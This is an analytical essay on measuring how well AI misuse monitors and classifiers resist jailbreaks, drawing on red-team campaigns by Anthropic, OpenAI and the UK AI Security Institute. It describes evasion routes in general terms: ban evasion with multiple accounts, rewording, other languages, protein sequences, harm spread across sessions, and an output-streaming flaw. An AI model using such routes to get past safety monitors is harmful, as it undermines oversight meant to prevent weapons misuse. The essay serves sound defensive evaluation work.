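OpenAI ran both kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra without the monitor. In one, it used prompts prepared in advance, and Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts. In the other, automated attackers read Astra's replies and changed their strategy over several turns. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the n attempts the attackers were allowed. This standard is much harsher, because if attempts were independent, a model that resisted 99% of them would resist all 100 in a set of 100 only 37% of the time. Astra did better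 than earlier models on this test too. That result is stronger evidence of robustness than the 97.3% refusal rate, because the attackers could adapt and OpenAI had kept all of them out of training.

### Thousands of hours against a prototype

*Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2025, describes a campaign in which people attacked the monitor while it was running. About 800 people applied through HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, and Anthropic invited 405 of them, from university professors to newcomers. The paper estimates that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending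 on how many of the questions the model answered.

Some of the conditions favoured the attackers. Anthropic told them how the system was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, and then let them try once more. A novice who wanted a weapon would not get this feedback and might not recognise a useless answer.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Anthropic also pooled each person's best answers, since an attacker can use a different jailbreak for each question. The most successful red teamer still had only six answers as detailed as the unguarded model's.

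The paper's "over 3,000 hours" is conservative. Anthropic's central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It based the estimate on usage logs, calibrated against the hours red teamers reported, which it warns may be too high. The central estimate comes to about 26 hours per active participant. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour, which is low for this kind of skill. It acknowledges that people with a stronger incentive might find stronger attacks.

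Anthropic also made a rough estimate of what the result would mean for a real weapons project. If the project has ten steps and the attacker, like the best red teamer, has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Anthropic offers this model only as an illustration, and the model's assumption that all the steps are equally hard doesn't fit the campaign. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question at half the detail, while only four answered the hardest. An attacker who could find the hardest answer in a textbook would have much better odds than 0.6%, and one who needed several hard answers would have worse odds.

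One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found that the classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but the software had then sent up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words. A replay test would have counted these answers as caught.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found faults in how the company's products were configured. These faults let harmful content go in or come out without triggering moderation, so improving the monitor would not have fixed them.

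### A stricter monitor than anyone could sell

The prototype that the red teamers attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The campaign therefore shows that classifiers can withstand a few hundred motivated attackers at that refusal rate, which is too high for a commercial product.

Anthropic then built more practical classifiers for chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The system refused over 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers had not been trained on these kinds of attempts.

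Nobody in the 3,000-hour campaign attacked these later classifiers. The paper's abstract gives the hours and the 0.38% two sentences apart. It describes the system the red teamers attacked as "early", but a hurried reader could easily conclude that one product had both the strength shown in testing and the low refusal rate.

Anthropic also reran a random tenth of the campaign's saved prompts on several versions of the system:

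| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| The same, with a classifier on users' messages | 2% |
| The same, with a second classifier on answers | 0.5% |

An improved version of the classifiers did even better than the prototype on these prompts, and it refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, far less than the prototype did. Anthropic cautions that the result may not be representative, because the red teamers had spent their time learning the prototype's weaknesses and had never targeted the new system.

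The first row shows how strongly a defence shapes the saved attacks. Even a model with no safety training gave a dangerous answer to only 16% of the prompts. Anthropic thinks this is because red teamers had altered their questions so much to get past the prototype. They would have asked different questions against a less strict system, and the saved prompts can't show what those questions would have been.

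In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration system to the public to test whether a usable version could withstand people trying to break it. The demonstration had eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. After an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts, four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Finding one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours of red-teaming showed that the demonstration system had such a jailbreak, which no number of saved prompts could have shown. It isn't good evidence that the demonstration system was weaker than the prototype, which went about 4,720 hours without one. If the two systems were equally strong, a single universal jailbreak found across all those hours would turn up in the demonstration 44% of the time.

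### Testers with inside knowledge

In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards with advantages no outsider would have. Its testers could read the company's policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors. They could also try unreleased prototypes and use models with some guardrails removed. OpenAI switched off its account bans for them, so they could keep going after the system detected them.

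The testers started with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, they found seven universal attacks, all of which also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, according to OpenAI. The company patched all seven. Because these attacks carried over, an attacker may be able to develop a method on one of a company's products and use it on the next.

The work continued, with meetings about once a week, until GPT-5 came out in August, and it produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. One of the institute's attacks still got past every layer of GPT-5's protection, and OpenAI was working on a patch when it published the system card.

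The monitor's results had looked much better on the Gray Swan platform, where OpenAI found that it "would have" blocked 58 of the 60 jailbreaks the company reviewed. The wording suggests that these attackers had beaten the model and that OpenAI applied the monitor afterwards, as in a replay test. If so, the result shows how the monitor handles attacks aimed at the model, whereas the institute's testers targeted the monitor itself and got past it.

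In the live part of the Gray Swan campaign, the system blocked red teamers once every four messages on average. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them eventually succeeded.

FAR.AI's testers had less time than the institute's. They spent 40 hours over two weeks on ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past only some of the defences. A month later they spent 80 hours in one week on GPT-5 and found several partial vulnerabilities, along with one possible attack that avoided the monitoring system entirely but made the answers much worse. They found no attack that got past every layer and kept the answers good.

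If testers find full jailbreaks at a steady average rate, finding none in 80 hours is compatible (at 95% confidence) with an average of one every 27 hours. A determined attacker could easily spend that long. So although the campaign was long enough to find an easy attack, it could not rule out a moderately hard one.

OpenAI argues that the institute's inside knowledge exposed failures that real attackers would have found much harder to reach. That is surely true of an attacker working alone for a weekend, but a public product faces far more people than one government team, some of them have months to spend, and policies and system designs can leak. Inside access lets a small team find in weeks what outsiders might find in a year, so a company that plans to run its product that long should want to know about these failures.

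The institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end of the campaign. Universal attacks on the full system now required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many flags. OpenAI concludes that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing one. That is plausible, but the campaign ran with account bans turned off, so it couldn't test this. The flags also come mostly while someone is developing the attack, so a person who received the finished method from a friend could use it from an account with a clean record.

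For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also gave similar access to four private red-teaming organisations. From early June 2026, their testers could read the reasoning monitor's chain of thought and see the classifiers' verdicts in real time. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing. It often developed one within hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. Biology may be better protected, since the monitor's recall is higher there. Still, a year after OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards with the institute's help, the institute bypassed a newer system within hours.

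### Letting computers search for attacks

Human testers are expensive and get tired, so companies also search for jailbreaks automatically. A program tries an attack and uses the system's response to choose the next one, which a replay test can't do.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on searches of this kind, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip. A single chip would have needed about 80 years. OpenAI scored the best universal jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks:

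| Conditions | Tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The first two rows check whether the jailbreak itself makes the model less capable, which many campaigns don't test. Some jailbreaks get an answer only by doing so, as with FAR.AI's possible attack on GPT-5. This one barely reduced the model's capability, so the safeguards caused the entire fall from 83.0% to 10.0%.

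All four figures are about hacking, and OpenAI published no equivalent score for biology. The 700,000 hours therefore don't measure how well the biological monitor works, even though the same system card covers both subjects. Biology is also harder to score this way, because a computer can check whether a hacking task succeeded, but a biology answer needs an expert or a rubric. A search that ran for 700,000 hours against a flawed rubric would get very good at exploiting its flaws. Anthropic's human red teamers exploited flaws in a rubric with much less practice.

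An automated search can also miss jailbreaks that people find. The UK AI Security Institute's testers were still producing new jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, despite the scale of OpenAI's search. Attackers can use automation too. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### How far does persistence get an attacker?

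The monitor in the o3 and o4-mini test missed 1.3% of dangerous conversations. If each attempt has the same chance m of being missed, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in n attempts is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a monitor's miss rate m is 1.3%, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 48% chance of getting at least one conversation past it.

But each attempt the monitor catches adds a flag to the attacker's account. Suppose the company closes an account at its third flag. The attacker then succeeds only if the monitor misses at least one of the first three attempts, which has a probability of 1 − 0.987³, or 3.8%. Closing the account lowers the attacker's chance of success here far more than any realistic improvement to the monitor would. Without the account rule, the miss rate would have to fall from 1.3% to below 0.08% to keep that chance at 3.8% over 50 attempts.

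Both results depend on assumptions that are probably wrong:

| Situation | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 50 independent attempts | 48% |
| Account closed at the third flag | 3.8% |
| Account closed at the third flag, but the attacker has 17 accounts | 49% |
| 50 attempts that all get the same verdict | 1.3% |
| 10 attempts by an attacker who learns | 53% |
| An attacker who learns, with the account closed at the third flag | 7.6% |

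The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Someone who sends the same kind of request 50 times may get the same verdict every time, which leaves their overall chance at 1.3%. An attacker who learns from each block does better than the formula predicts. In the table, the monitor's chance of missing the learner's request starts at 1.3% and rises by 1.3 percentage points after every block. By the tenth attempt, that attacker has a better than even chance of having got past the monitor at least once, while one who learns nothing needs 53 attempts. The rate of learning is invented, and only a live campaign could measure the real one.

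The starting rate of 1.3% is also doubtful, because the red teamers who produced it were apparently not trying to beat the monitor. The rate could be many times higher for people with the UK AI Security Institute's skills.

The third row shows how easily an attacker can get around the account rule by using multiple accounts. Seventeen accounts with three attempts each give the attacker 51 attempts, which brings the odds back to where they were. OpenAI looks for banned people who return under other names, so the rule's effectiveness depends largely on how well OpenAI can recognise them.

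A strict rule would also ban legitimate users. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in ten of a vaccine researcher's conversations, the researcher would lose their account after 30 conversations on average. Perhaps for this reason, OpenAI doesn't describe a fixed limit. Its thresholds vary between products, and a flagged account may get closer monitoring or stricter blocking instead of a ban. This makes researchers less likely to lose their accounts, but it may also give an attacker more than three attempts.

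However, an attacker would need more than one missed answer to build a weapon. If they needed ten dangerous answers, at a miss rate of 1.3% they would set off about 760 flags, unless they had a universal jailbreak.

### Attempts, hours or questions?

Companies report the results of live campaigns in at least three ways, and the results can point in different directions.

Success per attempt is the easiest measure to calculate. On Gray Swan's platform it was 0.98%. But the figure depends heavily on who is trying. If beginners had made another 28,000 failed attempts, the rate would have halved without GPT-5 being any safer. It also depends on what counts as an attempt, which could be one message or an hour of conversation.

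*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. That is about ninety times Gray Swan's rate for GPT-5, but the two tests used different models and attackers, and probably different definitions of a dangerous answer. The rate is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the products' monitors were running. The result supports the headline's claim that no model is fully resistant, but it doesn't show that chatbots became ninety times easier to attack in a year.

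Hours per finding comes closer to measuring how much work an attack takes, which is what a defender wants to know. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team took about ten minutes to jailbreak the first and over seven hours to jailbreak the second. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, also gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request.

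That is real progress, but the 40-fold figure overstates it a little. Davies mentions that his team beat the first model with a public attack they already knew. The ten minutes were therefore mostly spent looking up an attack, while the seven hours include the time to invent one. Without a published attack that worked on the first model, the difference might have been much smaller.

Davies calls the hours an attack takes a rough measure, but they allow useful comparisons when the same team attacks different targets. For one model, his team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the gap to companies' deliberate work on a few dangerous subjects, and finds that more capable models are only slightly more robust. Some companies' latest models took about five hours and others' took about 30 minutes, so an attacker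 with a choice would use one of the weaker models.

Comparisons between teams are much less reliable. Anthropic's prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack by a mixed crowd, while a government specialist broke another model in seven hours. This doesn't show that the prototype was hundreds of times stronger, because the specialists had years of practice and, in some projects, inside knowledge. Large totals of testing hours can also be uninformative without a count of the jailbreaks found. OpenAI cites more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns, but the result would be very different if those hours produced fifty jailbreaks than if they produced none.

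The share of questions answered comes closest to measuring harm, since a weapons project needs many answers, but it depends on which questions are chosen. In Anthropic's campaign, the easiest question was answered in more than seven times as many reports as the hardest. A company could raise a jailbreak's score from five answers out of ten to eight by replacing a few hard questions with easy ones. Anthropic rightly recommends choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered, but outsiders can't check the choice when the questions are too sensitive to publish.

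The three measures are most useful together. A company could describe a red team's skill and access, then report how many hours the team took to find its first universal jailbreak, what share of the questions the jailbreak got answered, and how many flags the team set off along the way. The number of flags would be especially valuable because readers could use it to judge whether an account rule would have stopped the team in time. OpenAI says only that the number of flags was large.

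### After the patch

When testers report a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, confirms that the monitor missed it, changes something and retries the attack, which now fails. The success rate of OpenAI's best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 fell from 10.0% to 0% in this way, and the company's seven universal attacks from 2025 no longer work either.

A retest like this shows that the repair worked, and repeating it later shows whether an update has undone the repair. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company checked that GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity safeguards still covered all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. But the 0% doesn't estimate how the system will do against the next attack, because OpenAI chose an attack that worked and then changed the system until it didn't. The retest had to come out at or near zero regardless of how many similar attacks still worked.

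If a company repairs a monitor by teaching it to recognise one jailbreak, a small change to the jailbreak may be enough to make it work again. Finding out why the jailbreak worked and removing the cause may stop a whole family of attacks. The original jailbreak succeeds 0% of the time on a retest after either repair. To tell the repairs apart, the company can give the patched system back to the people who found the attack and let them look for a variation that works.

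The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI did this repeatedly. By the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each of the cybersecurity jailbreaks that the institute had reported. The institute still expected further red teaming to find similar ones, which was reasonable because it had found some in every round. For the same reason, OpenAI ran new red teaming on Astra alongside its checks on old jailbreaks.

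There is a way to estimate how many attacks are left, which biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks. A company could have two teams attack the same version of a system separately, before it patches anything:

estimated total = first team's findings × second team's findings / findings in common

If one team finds seven universal jailbreaks and the other finds six, and three are the same, the estimated total is 7 × 6 / 3, or 14. The teams have found ten between them, so about four remain. If they have only one in common, the estimated total is 42. They have then found twelve, so about 30 remain, even though the number patched is similar in both cases.

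With numbers this small, the estimate is rough, and it will usually be too low because both teams tend to find the easy attacks and miss the hard ones. The estimate also requires the teams to work independently, unlike the red teamers in OpenAI's GPT-5 API campaign, who shared their discoveries. Even so, reporting how many attacks both teams found would be more informative than listing repairs, and OpenAI had several outside teams test GPT-5.6 before its release.

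Attackers also develop new attacks over time. Davies says his team has jailbroken every model it has tried to test, and that each time the defenders improved, the attackers built something more sophisticated. He expects attacks to keep getting more complex wherever dedicated people are trying. An unchanged monitor can therefore become easier to beat even if it still catches all of last year's attacks.

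## Which dangerous conversations are missing from the tests?

A monitor's recall applies only to the kinds of conversation in its test. If the red teamers all wrote in English about viruses, a recall of 98.7% doesn't show whether the monitor would catch a question in Korean about a nerve agent. OpenAI didn't break down its 309 conversations by subject, language, format or length, so outsiders can't tell which kinds the test included.

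Overall recall is a weighted average:

overall recall = sum, over all kinds, of (share of the test × recall on that kind)

A kind that makes up 1% of the test can therefore lower the overall figure by at most one percentage point, however badly the monitor does on it. Here is an invented test:

| Kind of dangerous conversation | In the test | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, in English prose | 900 | 891 | 99% |
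| Chemistry | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Other languages | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Biological sequences | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 971 | 97.1% |

A developer who wanted a better headline figure would gain more by catching every conversation in the first row (nine more catches) than every one in the fourth (eight more). Attackers, however, have more reason to use the fourth kind. If half of all dangerous conversations involved sequences, the same monitor would catch only 59% of the total. Kinds of conversation missing from the test don't affect the headline figure.

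Ten examples are also too few to measure a weak spot. Two catches out of ten are compatible with a recall anywhere from 2.5% to 56%, and getting within ten points either way takes about 100 examples. Two subjects, 17 languages, three formats and three lengths make 306 combinations, so OpenAI's 309 conversations would average about one per combination. At the pace of that campaign, red teamers would need about 99,000 hours to produce 100 unsafe conversations for every combination. Checking one feature at a time takes far less time. Red teamers could produce 1,700 conversations in about 5,500 hours, and spreading them evenly would give 100 in each language and several hundred for each subject, format and length.

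### Chemistry

OpenAI groups biological and chemical weapons together but prioritises biological tests, because biological threats could do more harm. It uses the results as indicators for both. The monitor for ChatGPT agent had the same emphasis. Its first tier checked only whether content was about biology, so a purely chemical question would have reached the second tier only by mistake. The category of high-risk dual use was defined in terms of self-replicating agents, which excludes chemicals.

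By July 2026, the first tier for GPT-5.6 also looked for chemistry, but OpenAI published no separate recall figure for chemistry. Recall on biology is a poor guide to recall on chemistry, because the same system did much worse on cybersecurity than on biology.

Anthropic has the opposite gap. Its prototype covered several kinds of weapon, but the practical classifiers that followed, and the public demonstration in February 2025, covered only chemical weapons. The low refusal rate and the 3,700 hours of public attacks are therefore evidence only about chemical weapons. Despite that success, Anthropic still had no reliable classifier for biology when it launched Fable 5.

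### Languages

Developers publish much more about how well their models work in other languages than about how well their monitors do. For o3, OpenAI hired professional translators to put a general knowledge exam into 13 languages. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran safety tests with long conversations in several languages, but the published results cover categories such as hate and self-harm, and the scores are for the model alone.

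*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a general safety classifier, warns that English tests can't certify that a classifier applies the same standard in other languages. The paper tests its classifier on roughly 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages. The developers also had to counter a tendency for non-Latin script alone to raise a harmless message's score. A monitor tested only in English could therefore miss dangerous questions in Hindi and block harmless ones. The multilingual test material was translated from English, however, so its questions may not resemble those a native speaker would ask.

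### Images and files

OpenAI expects attackers to use images. Its map of an attacker's steps includes troubleshooting with more than text, such as a photograph of a failed experiment. OpenAI also uses 350 virology questions to measure whether its models can give this kind of help. Every model it tested scored above the human average of 40%.

The safety tests with images have six categories: hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. Biology has no category of its own, though some of it may fall under "illicit". OpenAI ran the same tests on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The tests score the model's response, so there is still no published figure for how often the monitor catches dangerous help based on an image or an uploaded file.

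This gap may matter less than it seems, because the monitor also checks the answer, which is usually text. It can recognise a detailed explanation of what went wrong in an experiment without seeing the photograph. Short answers are harder to judge, since "the third one" could be harmless or dangerous depending on the photograph.

Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes questions that require a model to recognise a chemical from an image of its structure and judge whether to answer. Experts wrote both safe and dangerous questions for each chemical. Amazon used the questions to test a model, but a developer could also use them to test a monitor.

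### Agents that use tools

Tool use is better covered. In the expert campaign for ChatGPT agent, every conversation used tools such as the web browser. But the recall of 83.8% comes from a separate set of prompts and answers, and OpenAI gave no figure for tool calls. OpenAI also acknowledged that users might briefly see forbidden content in a summary of the agent's reasoning or actions, even if the monitor then blocked the final answer. A replay test that checks only the final answer would count this as a successful block. OpenAI considers such summaries unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

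An agent can also do harm through its actions. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In some, the user spread a harmful goal over several requests. In others, a third party planted a malicious instruction in material the agent read. Monitors that judged the agent's actions did well on both, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.99. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on planted instructions, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

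OpenAI's reasoning monitor sorts content into a taxonomy of biological threats, so it resembles the second type more than the first. It may not do as badly, since a biological threat usually involves biological text, but it might still miss an innocently worded step, such as an order to a supplier.

Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. In one example, the agent first commits to something harmful at message 25 and achieves the attacker's goal at message 68. A flag at message 71 comes too late, but ordinary recall would still count it. When the harm was spread over many requests, every monitor was poor at flagging it within the right stretch of the conversation.

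The transcripts are artificial. One AI model wrote the agents' replies and much of their tools' output. The tasks were not specifically about biology. Pramod and colleagues think results on such a benchmark probably overestimate real safety, because real attackers can be more inventive.

### Sequences instead of sentences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Most people and most language models can't tell from the string whether the protein would be toxic. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used 631 prompts to ask 32 models to design proteins resembling natural toxins. Software checked whether each answer contained a plausible protein and predicted whether it would be toxic. The share of prompts that produced a plausible, predicted-toxic sequence ranged from 0% to 50.7% across models, with a median of 11.4%. Twenty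 of the models refused fewer than 5% of the prompts.

Five language models then judged all 631 answers from the model with the highest rate. The software had flagged 320 of them, and the best judge identified 56 of these, or 17.5%. It also raised 49 false alarms among the other 311 answers, a false-positive rate of 16%, so it was almost as likely to call an unflagged answer dangerous as a flagged one. The other four judges each identified at most four of the flagged answers.

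The labels are predictions, and nobody made the proteins to test them, so the result doesn't show that 320 dangerous proteins went unnoticed. The judges also had to decide whether each answer was a genuine biosecurity threat, and an expert might reasonably decide that a small protein resembling a well-known venom is not. The 17.5% therefore reflects both an inability to interpret sequences and disagreement about what counts as a threat. A monitor that reads only the sequence would still need help from specialised biological software.

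A monitor can also read the request, which is in ordinary language. Quan and colleagues trained a small classifier on 600 prompts, half of them about toxins. It caught 624 of the 631 test prompts (98.9%), almost the same as the o3 monitor's recall, and wrongly flagged 3 of 300 harmless protein requests.

All ten errors were at the dual-use boundary. The seven misses described toxins that scientists also study for medicine, agriculture or basic biochemistry, in language that could have come from any of those fields. The three false alarms described proteins that have research uses but come from a bacterium or a blood-feeding animal. Quan and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that any classifier that reads only the prompt will have this problem.

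The 98.9% also depends on how the prompts are worded. Most of them follow a single English template. When Quan and colleagues had 50 of them reworded in four ways, the classifier caught 96%, 96%, 92% and 80% of the reworded prompts. Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose safety classifier, fell from 84.5% on the original prompts to between 0% and 52% on the reworded ones. With only 50 prompts in each group, the true rate behind the 80% could be between 67% and 89%, but Llama Guard's drop is far too large to be due to chance.

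Three of the models were also given Chinese translations of the prompts. Two produced flagged sequences for 55.0% and 33.0% of the Chinese prompts, at least as often as in English, and the third produced none. The paper doesn't report how the classifier did in Chinese.

### Many turns, sessions and accounts

Quan and colleagues also ran their classifier on 90 scripted conversations of four turns each. It judged one turn at a time and had no memory of the earlier ones. The table counts a conversation as caught from the first turn that the classifier flagged:

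| By the end of turn | Conversations caught, out of 90 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 51.1% |
| 2 | 83 | 92.2% |
| 3 | 88 | 97.8% |
| 4 | 88 | 97.8% |

The final figure is reassuring, but the classifier didn't flag 44 conversations at the first turn, and seven were still unflagged after the second. It was right to let some of these through. For one of the three types of script, it flagged only one opening message in 30, because the openings were harmless by themselves. The test didn't measure what the model had already told the user by turn three, so we don't know whether catching a conversation then is early enough.

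Longer conversations also produce more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 3.9% of harmless four-turn conversations. Quan and colleagues gave no false-positive rate for conversations, so readers can't weigh the 97.8% against false alarms.

A script can't change course after a block, as a human red teamer can. The 90 conversations also came from only three templates, so they may amount to far fewer than 90 independent trials. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier without memory could still miss harm spread thinly enough to keep each message below the threshold.

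A real project would last much longer than four turns, and the dangerous part might never appear in any one conversation. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors that judge each query alone miss harm spread over separate biology questions, and that tracking each user over time shows promise.

OpenAI has such a safeguard, called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tested it with GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence but reported no such test for biology. Tracking also fails if a user has several accounts that the company doesn't connect, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often it recognises banned users who return.

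### What the novice quiz showed

In July 2025, OpenAI considered whether people could collect dangerous information by asking for a little more detail each time or by combining harmless answers from several sessions. It judged the risk low because ChatGPT agent had helped novices only a little on a quiz.

OpenAI first did a trial run with experienced red teamers who had no background in biosafety. It then used a vendor to recruit contractors trained in science or engineering but not in biology. Participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent, then took two 60-minute quizzes, one about abrin (a plant toxin) and one about anthrax. They could use search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions, which OpenAI scored using a rubric that gave partial credit.

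The last column below is calculated from OpenAI's published averages and confidence intervals:

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 (−3 to +15) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 (−13 to +11) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d expresses a difference relative to how much individual scores vary:

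d = difference between the two averages / standard deviation of the scores

Here, a d of 0.6 corresponds to about 14 points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz. Statisticians conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so OpenAI's threshold was between the two.

OpenAI then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and got non-significant p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Non-significant results are usually inconclusive, but testing in the opposite direction would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, which is fair evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the agent didn't have a large effect on the scores.

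A smaller effect is still possible. The abrin scores suggest an effect size (d) of about 0.25, and the interval includes gains of up to 15 points, which would raise the average by a third. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.6, a study needs about 44 people in each group, roughly as many as OpenAI had. To detect a d of 0.25, it needs about 250 in each group. An average also hides the few people who gained the most, and they matter more than the rest if one capable attacker is enough to cause harm.

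The quiz is weaker still as evidence about piecemeal leakage. Each participant had one hour with the agent on one subject, whereas attackers in OpenAI's threat model return for weeks or months. OpenAI doesn't report asking anyone to spread requests over several sessions. A low score after an hour shows that participants didn't quickly get what they wanted from the product, but it doesn't measure how much someone could assemble over many conversations.

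The participants also didn't represent the trained biologists in the threat model, which covers both experts and novices. Experts are better able to combine harmless answers because they know which pieces are missing. In other OpenAI research that supports this concern, seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that didn't refuse. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. Among beginners, they saw the real threat "when a resourceful novice is willing to persist", which a contractor taking a one-hour quiz has little reason to do.

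OpenAI could have tested the claim directly by giving people several weeks and as many sessions as they liked, then having experts assess everything they had collected. This would be slow and expensive, but it would measure the risk the company was dismissing.

### Who are the red teamers?

Most of the people who produce test conversations are paid experts who spend only a few days on the work. The 19 in OpenAI's GPT-5 campaign averaged 20 hours each. One person working full time for three months would work about 500 hours. Five people working full time for six months would work about 5,200 hours, roughly the total that OpenAI cites for three campaigns.

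Even with the same total hours, many people working briefly will try a wide range of ideas, while a small group working for months can build on its failures and learn how the product behaves. Saved conversations from short campaigns will contain many first attempts and few results of long practice. The UK AI Security Institute's testers, who had months of work and inside knowledge, came closest to a determined group.

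Expertise also affects how people ask questions. A virologist describes a problem in technical terms, but the first user in OpenAI's threat model is a novice, who may describe the same problem vaguely and need many more follow-up questions. Novices could be easier for a monitor to catch because they have to ask for so much, or harder because they use fewer of the technical terms that tend to raise a classifier's score. No published test reports recall separately for novices and experts.

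Red teamers also risk nothing when the monitor flags them, so they can try bold requests that a real attacker might avoid for fear of the police. They can stop once an answer scores well on a rubric, whereas an attacker needs a correct answer and has to keep going until it works in a laboratory. Red-team material may therefore contain too many blatant requests and too few of the dull follow-up questions that make up most practical work.

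Finally, the company decides what its testers look for. The red teamers for ChatGPT agent chose from rubrics based on OpenAI's map of an attacker's steps, which describes how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. Even the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with biological queries that OpenAI gave them. This keeps the testing focused on what OpenAI considers most dangerous and avoids spreading hazardous ideas. But if OpenAI has overlooked a threat, its testers are unlikely to ask about it, and the omission won't lower the monitor's measured recall.

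## Do the scores hold after release?

Once a monitor is running on real traffic, reviewers can calculate its precision by reading the conversations it flags. Its developer can't calculate recall directly, because the conversations the monitor missed are among millions of unflagged ones that nobody reads or labels.

In the example of the service with 10 million conversations, 100 of them harmful, the monitor catches 99 and wrongly flags about 10,000 others, so the developer sees about 10,100 flags. The developer doesn't know how many conversations were harmful, so it can't tell that the monitor missed only one. Tracking the number of flags doesn't help much in detecting a decline either. If an update halved the monitor's recall, the total would fall by about 50, but chance alone could easily move it by 100 from one batch of traffic to the next. Reviewers might notice that they were confirming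 half as many harmful conversations, but they would see the same drop if half the attackers had stopped trying.

### Reading what the monitor let through

One check is to have experts read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If they read 10,000 and find nothing dangerous, then at 95% confidence, at most about 0.03% of unflagged conversations are dangerous. But in nearly 10 million unflagged conversations, that could still be about 3,000. The audit therefore can't rule out that a monitor that caught 99 dangerous conversations missed 3,000 others, which would be a recall of about 3%.

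The audit would probably find no harmful conversations even if the monitor had been switched off. All 100 would then go unflagged, but a random sample of 10,000 conversations would have only a 9.5% chance of including any of them.

Larger samples help, but slowly. The table assumes that experts take ten minutes per conversation and find nothing dangerous:

| Unflagged conversations read | Hours of reading | Misses still possible | Lowest recall still possible |
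|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 1,700 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 at random | 17,000 | 300 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 at random | 170,000 | 28 | 78% |
| 10,000 at random, from technical biology only | 1,700 | 25 | 80% |

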